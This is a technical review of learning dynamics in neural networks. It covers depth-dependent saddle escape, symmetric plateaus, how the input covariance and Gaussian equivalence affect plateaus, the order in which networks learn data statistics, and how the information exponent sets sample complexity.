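Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, worked out how the first escape depends on depth. In their networks, the first r layers start at scale ε and the remaining layers at scale one. The simplest version is a chain with one unit per layer, in which the r small weights all equal w and the others equal one. Near zero,

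dw/dt = Γw^(r−1),

where Γ is the length of the vector E[yx], the average of the label times the input. For r = 1 the weight grows at a constant rate, for r = 2 it grows exponentially, and for r ≥ 3 its relative growth rate is tiny at first and increases as it grows. The time to grow from ε to a threshold ϑ is (ϑ − ε)/Γ for r = 1, ln(ϑ/ε)/Γ for r = 2, and (ε^(2−r) − ϑ^(2−r))/((r − 2)Γ) for r ≥ 3. With Γ = 1 and ϑ = 0.1, the times are:

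| Small layers | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.099 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 90 | 990 |
| 4 | 4,950 | about 500,000 |
| 5 | 333,000 | about 333 million |

Rawal and DeWeese proved that the same dependence on ε holds in full networks with smooth activations such as tanh, one output and squared loss. Total depth and width change only the constant factor. In experiments, they fitted that constant at one value of ε for each r, and the formula then closely predicted the escape times at other values, including for networks trained on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs. The theorem requires Γ to be positive, so the target needs a linear component. Without one, the waiting time follows different rules that depend on the target's information exponent.

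The theorem does not cover ReLU, which is not smooth at zero. Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, derived the same kind of growth for networks in which every layer starts with small weights. They also proved that the deeper layers are close to rank one along the fastest escape direction, and gave an example in which the first layer has rank two. The first escape in a deep ReLU network therefore need not look like a single unit switching on in every layer.

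The table suggests a way to test which cause explains a plateau. The length of a symmetric plateau normally grows with ln(1/ε), because the asymmetry grows exponentially. If a plateau becomes about ten times longer when the initial weights are ten times smaller, a product of three small factors is a better explanation. Linear self-attention has three such factors in one layer (the key, query and value weights), and its escape time is also proportional to 1/ε.

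Modern networks won't necessarily show the same delays. Standard initialization schemes keep signals at roughly the same size from layer to layer, so a network that uses one has no small layers in Rawal and DeWeese's sense. Skip connections, which let a signal bypass some layers, also shorten the delays. Zhang and colleagues found that a four-layer linear network whose skip connection bypasses two layers learns much like a two-layer network, because the bypassed layers can stay near zero while the others grow.

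### Whether a symmetric plateau can follow

A student can leave a small-weight plateau without specializing. Rawal and DeWeese showed that when the teacher has several units and the student has one output, the student learns all the teacher's features together as it leaves the first saddle. This happens because E[yx] is a single vector however many units the teacher has, and the student's function grows along that vector. When the inputs have equal variance in every direction and the teacher units are perpendicular, the student's overlaps with the teacher's features grow in proportion to the teacher's output weights. Output weights of 2 and 1 give overlaps in the ratio 2 to 1. Equal output weights give equal overlaps, so the student leaves the first saddle having learned only the sum of the teacher's features.

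The committee machine also begins this way. Only its input weights are small, which corresponds to r = 1, so it leaves zero almost immediately and enters the symmetric plateau. A symmetric plateau can therefore follow a joint escape from zero.

If the output weights are trainable, the outcome depends more on the target. When the teacher's units are perpendicular and equally strong, swapping B₁ and B₂ leaves the task unchanged, so a student whose vectors all lie along B₁ + B₂ has no averaged gradient towards one over the other. Any separation has to grow from small leftover components, and a second plateau is likely even if the student's units have different lengths. If one teacher unit is stronger than the other, this symmetry is broken and tanh units may separate without a pause. Rawal and DeWeese's result covers only the first escape, and they leave open whether later delays follow.

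The angle between the teacher's vectors could help tell the two plateaus apart. Inoue, Park and Okada found in *On-Line Learning Theory of Soft Committee Machines with Correlated Hidden Units* that gradient descent takes longer to break the symmetry when the teacher's vectors are more alike. The small-weight plateau should instead be shorter, because similar vectors add up to a larger Γ. For two equal teacher units, changing the angle from 90 to 60 degrees raises Γ by 22 percent, which shortens this plateau by about 18 percent if the constant stays the same.

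Inoue and colleagues also found that natural gradient descent, which adjusts each step for how strongly the weights affect the network's output, removes the symmetric plateau when the learning rate is low. It would remove the one-unit linear network's plateau too, so removing a plateau this way doesn't show which of the two causes produced it.

### Can permutation symmetry explain both?

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the progressive breaking of permutation symmetry could unify stage-like learning across architectures. This is well supported for committee machines, where Ahr and colleagues attribute both the equilibrium transition and the plateaus of online learning to permutation symmetry. The idea also fits linear self-attention, where the idle heads are interchangeable until one of them outgrows the rest. In shallow ReLU networks, Bantzis and colleagues describe how a later step can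 bring in a new group of parallel units or split an existing group in two. Splitting a group is close to specialization in the original sense.

The one-unit linear network has a plateau but only one hidden unit, so permutation symmetry cannot cause every plateau. The network does break a different symmetry, since u and v can end up both positive or both negative. Wider linear networks also fit the permutation explanation poorly. Their units acquire different sizes as they leave zero, but adding units hardly changes the loss curve, so the differences between units cannot determine the timing. The relevant symmetry in these networks is also larger than permutation, because rotating the hidden units into one another leaves a linear network's function unchanged.

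Permutation symmetry therefore explains where saddles come from more convincingly than it explains why a network stays near one. How long the network stays there depends on how small the missing component is and how fast it grows. In the committee machine, that component is a difference between units, while in a linear network it can be a direction that all the units still lack.

The two causes also respond to different interventions. Pushing the units apart early, as Barber and colleagues did, should shorten a symmetric plateau but does nothing for a network whose only problem is small initial weights in several layers. Scaling up those weights fixes that problem but also increases the initial differences between units, so an experiment on a modern network would have to vary the weight scale and the differences between units separately.

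## Gaussian inputs: what the covariance of real data does to the plateau

The committee machine's inputs are independent and Gaussian, whereas neighboring pixels in an image tend to be bright or dark together. The theory can include these correlations exactly. Its equations also don't require the pixels to be Gaussian, only the pre-activations to be jointly Gaussian for the weights that training reaches. By the central limit theorem, a pre-activation that sums thousands of weakly dependent terms of similar size is nearly Gaussian, even when every pixel is either black or white.

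### Equations for correlated inputs

If the inputs have covariance matrix Σ, the covariance between a student pre-activation and a teacher pre-activation is JᵢᵀΣBₙ, which replaces the overlap Rᵢₙ. Each training step adds a multiple of the input ξ to Jᵢ, so the rate of change of this new overlap depends on the average of δᵢ × ξᵀΣBₙ. That average depends on JᵢᵀΣ²Bₙ, whose rate of change depends on JᵢᵀΣ³Bₙ, and so on.

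Yoshida and Okada therefore defined overlaps of every order e, with JᵢᵀΣᵉBₙ as the student-teacher overlap and matching definitions for Q and T. The first-order overlaps determine the error, and the rate of change of the order-e overlaps depends only on orders 1 and e + 1. The chain closes because a covariance matrix with d distinct eigenvalues satisfies a polynomial equation of degree d. For two eigenvalues,

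Σ² = (λ₁ + λ₂)Σ − λ₁λ₂I,

so the second-order overlaps are combinations of orders 0 and 1. With two student units and two teacher units, the seven changing numbers become 14, or 7d in general.

Yoshida and Okada conclude that the covariance affects learning only through its eigenvalues, so it doesn't matter which pixels are correlated. This holds for a typical random teacher when there are few distinct eigenvalues. If the teacher's weight vectors lie mostly along high-variance directions, the values of T are different and the student learns at a different speed.

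### Low plateaus and short plateaus

Yoshida and Okada trained a two-unit student on labels from a two-unit teacher, using three kinds of input: IRIS (four measurements each of 150 flowers), MNIST, and Gaussian noise with as many dimensions as MNIST. They trained from 20 random starts on each. The loss curves differed greatly even though the architecture was the same.

They then solved the equations for erf units. Reducing the variance equally in all directions made the plateau longer and lower, and its length grew faster than the inverse of the variance. The formulas of Saad and Solla and of Worschech and Rosenow show how strong this effect is for two units and a small learning rate:

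| Input variance | Time constant of escape | Plateau error, as a share of the error at zero weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.2/η | 3.5% |
| 0.1 | about 4,000/η | 0.1% |

Small inputs keep the units on the nearly linear part of the activation function, where two different units can compute little more than two identical ones. Specialization can then remove only the small error due to the remaining nonlinearity, so the gradient that drives the units apart is weak.

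This is why Yoshida and Okada think that MNIST runs may contain long plateaus that go unnoticed. A run that stops on such a plateau looks converged. As evidence, they cite the average eigenvalue, which is 15.9 for IRIS and 0.112 for MNIST. The comparison is loose because IRIS has only four inputs and 15.9 is the mean square of the raw measurements. More than 90 percent of that value comes from the measurements' averages, whereas the theory assumes inputs with mean zero.

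When Yoshida and Okada spread out the eigenvalues of the input covariance, moving half up and half down while keeping the average at 1, the plateau became shorter. In Worschech and Rosenow's formula, the asymmetry between units grows at a rate proportional to the mean squared eigenvalue, if the teacher's vectors stay uncorrelated. With half of the eigenvalues at 0.2 and half at 1.8, that mean is 1.64, so the time constant is 39 percent shorter than when every eigenvalue is 1.

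### Power-law spectra

Many real data sets have a few directions of large variance and many of small variance. Worschech and Rosenow modeled this with L distinct eigenvalues proportional to 1/l^(1+β), for l from 1 to L, and kept the total variance fixed. For large L and M, the escape time is proportional to M²/(ηL). With β = 1 and ten distinct eigenvalues, the mean of the squared eigenvalues is about 4.5, so the units separate about 4.5 times as fast as with equal variances. In an example with two units and 1,024 inputs, the plateau shrank as L increased and eventually disappeared, so the units still specialized but the error no longer paused first.

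Late in training, the error falls like α^(−β/(1+β)) over a long stretch instead of exponentially. For β = 1, a tenfold reduction in error takes a hundred times as many examples. A power-law spectrum therefore weakens both features that make the transition look abrupt, the plateau before it and the steep drop after it.

Unequal input variances also make the plateau less uniform. Random teacher vectors are almost perpendicular in high dimensions when the variances are equal, but with β = 1 and as many distinct eigenvalues as inputs, the typical first-order overlap between two teacher vectors stays at about 0.63 of a vector's overlap with itself, however large N is. Worschech and Rosenow found that the height and length of the plateau then vary from teacher to teacher. The student units still behave alike, but they overlap more with some teacher units than with others.

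Faster escape followed by slower convergence also occurs without specialization. Braun, Loureiro and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Escape, Slow Convergence*, studied phase retrieval, in which a student with a single unit learns the square of a projection of the input. With only one unit, there is no permutation symmetry to break. They proved that under gradient flow with power-law inputs, the time to leave the initial low-correlation state is at most of order ln N. In their analysis, steeper spectra speed up this escape, but low-variance directions slow the convergence that follows.

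### When structured inputs behave like Gaussian ones

All these results assume Gaussian inputs or at least Gaussian pre-activations. Gaussian equivalence is the claim that replacing the inputs with Gaussian ones that have the same means and covariances would not change the learning curve. Goldt, Mézard and colleagues (2019) derived it for the hidden manifold model, a model of structured data, in *Modelling the influence of data structure on learning in neural networks*.

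The model starts from D independent Gaussian latent variables c. A matrix F maps them to N numbers u = Fc/√D, and applying a nonlinear function f to each number gives the input x = f(u). The teacher computes the label from c, while the student receives only x. The inputs thus lie on a D-dimensional curved surface, as images are thought to, and the label depends on the position on that surface.

If f is the sign function, every input component is +1 or −1. The pre-activations still become jointly Gaussian when N and D go to infinity together, the numbers of student and teacher units stay fixed, and the student's weights do not align too closely with the columns of F. The function f then matters only through its mean, its correlation with u and its mean square. For the sign function, the student learns as if each input were 0.80u plus independent noise with variance 0.36.

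Specialization still occurs with this kind of data. In a run with 10,000 inputs, 100 latent variables and two units in each network, all the student-teacher overlaps first rose together and then separated, in close agreement with the equations. A search from 1,000 starting values found two types of fixed point, an unspecialized saddle and a specialized solution.

Goldt, Loureiro and colleagues (2020), in *The Gaussian equivalence of generative models for learning with shallow neural networks*, proved a version of the equivalence with explicit conditions for single-layer generators like this one. They conjectured that it extends to deep generators and tested it on images generated by a network trained on CIFAR-10. The equations closely predicted the learning curve of a two-unit student, using only the covariances among the inputs and between inputs and latent variables. The labels in this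 test came from a teacher with random weights, whereas real labels may depend on the third- and higher-order statistics that a Gaussian replacement discards.

Goldt, Mézard and colleagues also showed a plateau with real labels by training erf networks of different widths to tell odd from even digits in MNIST. All of the networks first reached about the error of a network with one hidden unit, and the wider ones later improved on it. The same happened on CIFAR-10. This is better evidence than a single loss curve because it shows that the wide networks at first gained nothing from their extra units. It does not show that the units were equal, though. The networks started from very small weights in both layers, so the units could also have been parallel or idle, as in saddle-to-saddle dynamics.

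### Low-dimensional data and tokens

The equivalence needs many latent variables, but the image surface has an estimated dimension of only about 14 for MNIST and 35 for CIFAR-10. In simulations with 25 to 200 latent variables, the final error moved towards the theoretical value as the dimension grew. Small dimensions therefore changed the error but did not prevent specialization. However, the simulations used a random F, which spreads every latent variable over all the inputs and so helps the central limit theorem apply.

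A steep spectrum shortens the plateau, but it can also make the calculation of the plateau's length unreliable, even when the data have many dimensions. The calculation assumes Gaussian pre-activations. For random weights, Goldt, Loureiro and colleagues note that this requires inputs whose length hardly varies between examples and whose variance is spread over many directions. Worschech and Rosenow estimated β at about 0.3 for a large set of CIFAR-like images. An exact power law with that β and 1,024 eigenvalues puts more than a quarter of the variance in one direction. If the data are not Gaussian along that direction, the pre-activations may not be either.

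Tokens are a harder case. A one-hot code represents each token as a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so a unit's pre-activation is just its weight for the current token. The central limit theorem doesn't apply because there is no sum over many inputs. If the weights start as random Gaussian values and all tokens are equally common, the pre-activations are Gaussian at first. But each example changes only the weights for its own token, and the distribution need not stay Gaussian during training. For example, if a unit learns one weight for half of the vocabulary and another for the rest, its pre-activation takes only two values.

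Uneven token frequencies make this worse. If frequency is inversely proportional to rank in a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the most common token accounts for about 9 percent of the text. In modular addition, the usual grokking task, the pre-activation is a sum of two weights, one for each number, which is still far too few for the sum to be approximately Gaussian. An embedding layer, which turns tokens into dense vectors, does not solve the problem, because each token still has only one vector.

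The saddles from duplicated units do not depend on Gaussian inputs, so a network that reads tokens can still have a symmetric state and leave it by specializing. But a short list of overlaps no longer describes such a network, so the theory cannot predict the height or length of its plateau.

### After the network has learned features

If the inputs are exactly Gaussian, the first layer's pre-activations are Gaussian for any weights, including trained ones. If the inputs are not Gaussian, they may still look Gaussian in most directions, but training can break the equivalence by turning the weights towards a direction in which they don't. Training can also break the equivalence at the second hidden layer of a deep network, which receives learned features that are not Gaussian even if the original inputs are.

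*Characterization of Gaussian Universality Breakdown in High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Minimization* (Yaakoubi, Louart and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the first situation for linear predictors trained with convex losses. On a new input, the trained predictor's output behaves like the input's projection on the average trained weight vector plus independent Gaussian noise, so it is Gaussian only if that projection is. When the data form two clusters, a good classifier has to use the direction that separates them, and the distribution of the data along that direction has two peaks. The derivation rests partly on an unproved extension of a theorem about Gaussian data, but experiments on MNIST also showed the failure, since predictions that assumed Gaussian outputs did not match the measured error.

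Yaakoubi and colleagues found that for a linear target and squared loss, the error depends only on means and covariances, even when the outputs are not Gaussian. This exception does not apply to the committee machine. Although it also uses squared loss, its output is a nonlinear function of the pre-activations, so the error depends on their full distribution.

Targets with few relevant directions cause a related failure. In *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it*, Wen, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied networks with fixed random first-layer weights, in which the numbers of features and examples grow like the square of the input dimension. They compared a polynomial of a single projection with one that has random coefficients on all terms of the same degrees. Gaussian equivalence predicts the same error for both. This prediction was correct for the random-coefficient polynomial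 but failed for the single-projection one whenever the training loss or the test loss was not quadratic. The trained network's output contained a squared projection along the target's direction, which stays non-Gaussian in any dimension. Adding such components to the Gaussian model corrected the predictions, and Wen, Hu and colleagues proved that this works for a large class of targets, including the multi-index targets used in specialization theory.

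Gaussian equivalence can be repaired in a similar way when the first layer learns. *A Theory of Non-Linear Feature Learning with One Gradient Step* (2023) shows that one large gradient step breaks the equivalence, and that the trained features then behave like the untrained ones plus a few strong components. *Asymptotics of feature learning in two-layer networks after one gradient-step* (2024) treats the data as Gaussian conditional on its projection onto the learned direction. In that regime, the network can fit nonlinear functions along the learned direction but only linear ones in other directions. *Asymptotic Analysis of Two-Layer Neural Networks after One Gradient Step* (2025) extends this conditional equivalence to inputs that form several Gaussian clusters. However, these results cover a single gradient step, not a full training run with a plateau.

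Demir and Doğan (2026), in *Decomposing SGD Dynamics in Neural Networks*, followed online training for longer, with a number of examples proportional to the input dimension. Their main simulation used independent Gaussian inputs and as many hidden units as inputs. Training made the hidden units' weights correlated even outside the teacher's directions, where the weights carry no information about the target. With 1,000 inputs, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of inner products between these parts of the weights was about 63, compared with at most about 4 for random initial weights. In a small committee machine, the overlaps Q include such correlations exactly. A theory of wide networks that replaces this part of the weights with unstructured noise would leave them out, even for Gaussian inputs.

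## Higher-order statistics: learning means and covariances first

A Gaussian replacement discards the higher-order cumulants of the data. First-order cumulants are means, second-order cumulants are covariances, and those of order three and above describe relationships that means and covariances leave out. Formally, cumulants are the Taylor coefficients of log E[exp(t·x)] in t. For a Gaussian this function is quadratic, so every cumulant above the second order is zero. For a single variable with mean zero and variance one, the fourth cumulant, or excess kurtosis, is E[x⁴] − 3, which equals −2 for a coin flip between +1 and −1.

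Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2023), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, conjecture that a network learning to classify its inputs relies on low-order statistics first and uses higher orders as training continues. This distributional simplicity bias differs from the older claim that networks learn simple functions before complex ones. A single sigmoid unit trained to separate two classes that fill two rectangles in a plane shows the difference. Its decision boundary is always a straight line, so its function never becomes more complex, but the line turns during training. At first the weight vector points along the difference between the class means, then it takes the covariance within the classes into account, and finally the fourth cumulants push the boundary towards the best possible one.

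Networks also tend to fit slowly varying (low-frequency) functions before rapidly varying ones, but this is a different claim from learning means and covariances first. In *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks*, Ricci, Merger and Goldt (2026) split images into waves, each with an amplitude and a phase. If an image's statistics are the same at every position, the amplitudes determine the covariance and the phases affect only higher-order statistics. They trained a two-layer network to tell photographs of cotton from photographs of lace, then tested it on images whose phases they had swapped between the classes. The swap made little difference early in training but later made the network do worse, so it had begun to use the phases. Amplitudes and phases exist at every frequency, so learning amplitudes before phases is not the same as learning low frequencies first.

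### Substitutes for images

To test the conjecture on a deep network, Refinetti and colleagues trained copies of ResNet18, an 18-layer convolutional network, on substitutes for CIFAR-10. They measured each copy's accuracy on real test images and noted how long it matched the accuracy of a copy trained on the real data.

| Training images | What they preserve | Steps with matching accuracy |
|---|---|---|
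| One Gaussian per class | means and covariances | about 50 |
| Images from adversarially trained generators | some higher-order structure too | about 1,000 |
| Images from a diffusion model | more of it | about 2,000 |

The Gaussian stage, in which means and covariances are sufficient, lasts less than 0.1 percent of a full training run. A run has about 78,000 steps at the standard settings of Refinetti and colleagues, which are 200 passes through the data in batches of 128. The later substitutes do not correspond to exact orders, because no distribution has nonzero cumulants up to order three or four and zero cumulants beyond. The bias does not seem to depend on random initial weights, which Refinetti and colleagues considered as a cause because sums over many random weights are nearly Gaussian. A ResNet18 already trained on ImageNet, a much larger image collection, went through the same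 stages faster.

Two networks can have equal accuracy for different reasons, so matching curves are indirect evidence. In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) reversed the design by training only on real images and testing on artificial ones. In one test, they edited images of one class so that their means and covariances matched those of another class, while changing the pixels as little as possible. After about 1,000 of 65,536 training steps, a ConvNeXt network (a recent convolutional design) assigned more than 40 percent of the edited images to the new class. Random guessing would give 10 percent, and a network unaffected by the edit should score well below that.

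Their other test used maximum-entropy images, which match a class's statistics up to a given order and are otherwise as random as possible. Accuracy peaked earlier on images that preserved only first-order statistics than on those that also preserved covariances. By the end of training, accuracy on both had usually fallen, often to below chance. The network therefore stops classifying images by their low-order statistics alone, a change that accuracy on real images would not reveal.

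The bias toward learning means and covariances first also appears without class labels. In *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models*, Bardone, Merger and Goldt (2026) trained a network to remove noise from CIFAR-10 images. For about 1,000 steps, the network did as well on Gaussian samples with the same means and covariances as it did on the images.

### Substitutes for text

Text has means and covariances once each token is encoded as a one-hot vector. Belrose and colleagues proved that the moments of text encoded this way are the frequencies of tokens and of combinations of tokens, so the frequencies of token pairs are second-order statistics. They tested Pythia, a family of open language models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, on text generated from the frequencies of single tokens or of adjacent pairs. The loss reached its low point on the single-token text first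 and then on the pair text, both between training steps 64 and 256. Both losses then rose until about step 1,000 and fell again, apparently because the models had learned to infer a text's statistics from its earlier part. The test is therefore hard to interpret after that point.

For higher orders, *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers* (Rende, Gerace and colleagues, 2024) uses text generators built from simplified attention layers, with attention weights that do not depend on the input and a squaring step between layers. A generator with n layers can represent interactions among up to 2^(n−1) + 1 tokens. Rende and colleagues trained an ordinary transformer to fill in missing words in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and tested it on substitute texts made with these generators. The losses on all the substitutes stayed close together for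 about 20 passes through the data. After about 60 passes, the loss on the low-order substitutes had leveled off, while the loss on the highest-order one was still falling. Rende and colleagues produced the substitutes by gradually altering real sentences and could not rule out that traces of the originals remained.

They also trained a small next-word predictor on simple children's stories. Its loss on substitutes with low-order interactions stopped improving within 500 steps. The model therefore learned in stages, but its overall loss fell smoothly, without a plateau.

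### The mixed cumulant model

Bardone and Goldt (2024), in *Sliding Down the Stairs*, designed a classification task that shows when plateaus do appear. Half of the inputs are d-dimensional Gaussian noise. The other half have the form

x = β_m m + √β_u λu + S(√β_v νv + z),

where m, u and v are fixed random directions, the β's set the strengths of the three signals, and z is noise. The latent variable λ is Gaussian with variance one, and ν is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The matrix S shrinks the direction v by a factor of √(1 + β_v), which gives it the same variance as the noise. A difference in means therefore reveals m and a difference in covariance reveals u. If λ and ν are independent, only higher-order cumulants reveal v. With β_v = 10, the fourth cumulant along v is −2 × (10/11)², or about −1.65.

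A two-layer ReLU network with 512 hidden units and d = 128 learned the three directions in that order. Bardone and Goldt tracked its progress using test sets with one or two of the signals removed. Long plateaus separated the stages of learning, and the network needed more than a million training steps to start using v.

The reason for the long wait is visible in a single neuron whose weight vector w has length one. Its overlaps with the hidden directions are α_u = w·u and α_v = w·v. Without the mean signal, and while both overlaps are small, they approximately follow

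dα_u/dt = 2aα_u + cα_v

dα_v/dt = cα_u + 4bα_v³,

where a and b are positive constants and c is zero if λ and ν are independent. (A further term, −2aα_u²α_v, can only slow the growth of α_v.) Both overlaps start at about d^(−1/2). With c = 0, α_u grows exponentially and becomes large after a time of about ln(d)/(4a). But α_v grows at a rate proportional to its own cube, which takes about d/(8b). The noise of individual examples also forces a step size about d times smaller. Bardone and Goldt proved that the neuron needs on the order of d ln² d examples to find u when u is the only signal, and at least d³ to find v when v is. Adding an independent u does not help it find v at small step sizes.

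### Correlated signals shorten the last plateau

If λ and ν are positively correlated, c is positive and α_v no longer has to grow by itself. The neuron aligns with u quickly, and the term cα_u pulls it towards v at the same time. The number of examples needed to learn v then drops to the same order as for u, d ln² d. For d = 128, ignoring constants, that is about 3,000, compared with 2.1 million for d³.

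Bardone and Goldt repeated the two-layer simulation with ν equal to the sign of λ. The plateaus disappeared, and the network began to use non-Gaussian structure after about 10,000 steps. The coefficients λ and ν have to vary together for this to happen; making the directions u and v overlap does not have the same effect.

The covariance first moves the weights toward v, and the higher-order signal then becomes strong enough to follow. The covariance contains a new term that links u and v. At the strengths used in the simulation, the direction of largest variance has an overlap of about 0.29 with v, compared with about 0.09 for a random direction. A Gaussian with the same covariance stopped matching the network's behavior after about 10,000 steps, so the network was already using the higher-order cumulants by then. For a single neuron, the proof requires α_u and α_v to start with the same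 sign, which happens in half of all runs. The two-layer network did not have this problem, probably because some of its many units start with the right signs.

The same network trained on CIFAR-10 also moved from Gaussian to non-Gaussian structure without a plateau. Correlated latent variables and uneven variances are two possible reasons. Ricci and colleagues proved that when all directions have equal variance, a single neuron needs on the order of N³ examples to detect a signal in the phases of N-dimensional inputs. In their experiments on textures, ImageNet and CIFAR-100, setting all amplitudes to one delayed learning considerably. Giving all classes the same realistic amplitudes sped it up again, even though the amplitudes then carried no information about the class. Power-law spectra thus shorten this delay as well as the committee machine's plateau. Learning simpler statistics first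 need not produce an abrupt transition, and realistic images seem to have the features that make the transition smooth.

### Where the order-parameter equations fail

The equations of specialization theory assume that pre-activations are Gaussian. In *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) trained a network with eight hidden units to distinguish artificial one-dimensional images by how far correlations between pixels extended. The images had 400 pixels and sharp edges. At first, the equations for an equivalent Gaussian data set predicted the test error accurately. They failed after about 100 examples per pixel, or 40,000 in all, as the weights of some units began to concentrate on small patches of the image and the pre-activations stopped being Gaussian. In a control run on Gaussian images with the same covariances, the equations stayed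 accurate.

The failure is unavoidable whenever higher-order structure improves performance on the task, because training then turns the weights towards non-Gaussian directions. Adding more covariances to the order parameters does not help, and Bardone and Goldt note that nobody yet knows which quantities should replace them. The equations could still closely describe a transition within the Gaussian stage, but that stage took up a tiny part of the ResNet18 run. The classical formulas for the plateau's height and length therefore have little support for a jump late in training, unless the pre-activations are also Gaussian at that point.

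### Frequency as a rival explanation

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, raise the possibility that networks are biased towards patterns that occur disproportionately often, and that low-order patterns happen to be the common ones in natural data. In text, this is hard to distinguish from a bias towards low-order patterns themselves, because a pair of tokens can never occur more often than either of its members. Both explanations predict the Pythia results.

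Artificial data better separate a pattern's frequency from its order. In the mixed cumulant model, every input of the second class contains both u and v, and v has the larger coefficient in the simulation, yet the network learned u far earlier. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained a network on 32 binary inputs to report the value of one input and whether the sum of four others was odd. Both features were equally frequent, but the network learned the single input almost at once and the odd-or-even feature much later. If the inputs are independent and balanced, the odd-or-even feature is uncorrelated with any one, two or three of its four inputs, so it is a high-order pattern. Frequency therefore cannot be the whole explanation, though it may well contribute in natural data. A direct test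 on text would need a corpus in which a high-order pattern is common and a low-order one is rare.

### Can one unit go through the stages alone?

A single unit has no permutation symmetry to break, yet the perceptron of Refinetti and colleagues learned means, covariances and higher-order cumulants in turn. Bardone and Goldt's proof of the long delay in learning v also concerns one neuron. So neither the order of learning nor the delay requires units to break their permutation symmetry. Nor does the concentration of weights on small patches, which *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields* (2025) reports in a single-neuron model when the excess kurtosis of the pixels is negative enough.

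Units can also differentiate without using higher-order statistics of the inputs. When Ingrosso and Goldt trained a network with 100 hidden units on the Gaussian control images, the units divided into two groups, one for short-range and one for long-range correlations, and none of them concentrated on a small patch.

Some staged plateaus come from small weights instead. Rende and colleagues trained a three-layer version of their simplified attention model on artificial sequences with four-token interactions. The loss plateaued at the best two-token approximation and again at the best three-token one, while the last layer's weights moved first, then the middle layer's, then the first layer's. A simplified two-layer version has the familiar small-weight plateau, but three-way correlations in the data determine how fast the first layer's weights grow.

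Extra units may still help a network learn higher-order statistics sooner. In simulations from *Learning from higher-order correlations, efficiently* (Székely, Bardone and colleagues, 2023), two-layer networks needed about d² examples to detect a direction hidden in the higher-order cumulants, fewer than the d³ needed by a single neuron trained online. Bardone and colleagues found that a narrow denoising network's weights stayed near zero, whereas a wide network learned the hidden direction. They suggest that units in the wide network may push one another apart, but they did not test this.

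The committee machine's transition fits the pattern of learning low-order statistics first if we count the label among the variables. The average of the label times one input component gives only the sum B₁ + B₂. To tell B₁ from B₂, the student needs averages of the label times three input components. Leaving the symmetric plateau is thus one way of starting to use higher-order statistics. A test with substitute data cannot distinguish this from a single neuron starting to use them, so an experiment has to compare the units with one another to tell the two apart.

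## Information exponent and leap complexity: how the target sets the waiting time

A network needs more examples to find a direction in its inputs when that direction is detectable only in high-order averages. For Gaussian inputs, theorists can use the target's expansion in Hermite polynomials to calculate how many more it needs.

### The information exponent

After the constant 1, the first three Hermite polynomials are

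He₁(z) = z, He₂(z) = z² − 1, He₃(z) = z³ − 3z.

If z is a standard Gaussian variable, the average product of two different Hermite polynomials Heⱼ(z) is zero. A function g(z) therefore splits into uncorrelated parts, one per degree, and the size of the degree-j part is proportional to E[g(z)Heⱼ(z)]. Suppose the label is g(v·x), where x has d independent standard Gaussian components and v is an unknown unit vector. The information exponent k of this single-index target is the lowest degree j ≥ 1 with a nonzero part.

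ReLU and the sigmoid have exponent 1, and z² and |z| have exponent 2. Similar functions can have different exponents. The exponent of z³ is 1 because z³ = He₃ + 3He₁, but z³ − 3z has exponent 3. For z²exp(−z²), *Improved high-dimensional estimation with Langevin dynamics and stochastic weight averaging* (2026) gives an exponent of 4.

Now let the student be a single unit that computes g(w·x), with w also of length one and overlap m = w·v. The average of Heⱼ(w·x)Heⱼ(v·x) is proportional to mʲ. When m is small, the lowest degree dominates, so the loss falls below its starting value only by an amount proportional to mᵏ. The slope is then proportional to m^(k−1), and gradient descent gives

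dm/dt ≈ c m^(k−1).

Rawal and DeWeese's chain of small layers follows the same equation, with the number of small layers in place of k. The experimenter chooses the starting value in their chain, but here it depends on the dimension d, because a random w has an overlap m of about d^(−1/2) whatever the scale of its weights. From that start, the time m takes to reach order one does not grow with d for k = 1, grows like ln d for k = 2, and grows like d^((k−2)/2) for larger k.

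Noise adds to the cost when k is 3 or more. With step size δ/d, one unit of time takes d/δ examples, so the signal needs T = d^(k/2)/δ examples. Over those T examples, noise moves m by about δ√T/d, which has to stay below the starting overlap of d^(−1/2). The largest step that satisfies this is δ = √(d/T), and substituting it gives T = d^(k−1). Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020), in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, proved these counts up to logarithmic factors:

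| Information exponent | Examples needed | With 3,000 inputs, ignoring constants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | d | 3,000 |
| 2 | d ln d | 24,000 |
| 3 | d² | 9 million |
| 4 | d³ | 27 billion |

The theorem assumes that the overlap starts positive, as it does in half of all runs. The sign makes no difference for even exponents, but for odd ones a negative overlap shrinks back towards zero.

The student uses almost all its examples in the search. Once the overlap is of order one, it needs only about d more, whatever the exponent. In Ben Arous and colleagues' simulations with 3,000 inputs, students that started at an overlap of 0.5 learned within 1.5 million examples, whether the target was z² or z³ − 3z. Students that learned z³ − 3z from random weights had 90 million examples and used nearly all of them to reach a noticeable overlap.

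### Lower bounds for ordinary gradient descent

The algorithm in this theorem rescales the weight vector to length one after every step, and the d^(k−1) lower bound for k ≥ 3 also requires very small steps. For larger steps, the same argument rules out success only with fewer than about d^(k/2) examples. Ordinary training does not rescale the weights and often uses large steps, so it could in principle learn much faster.

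Barzilai and Shamir (2026) closed most of this gap in *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries*. They proved that a two-layer network trained by unmodified stochastic gradient descent, one fresh example at a time, needs at least about d^(k−1) examples (or d, if k = 1), again up to logarithmic factors. Their theorem allows learning rates up to about d^(−1/2), whereas the earlier theorem required about d^(−k/2).

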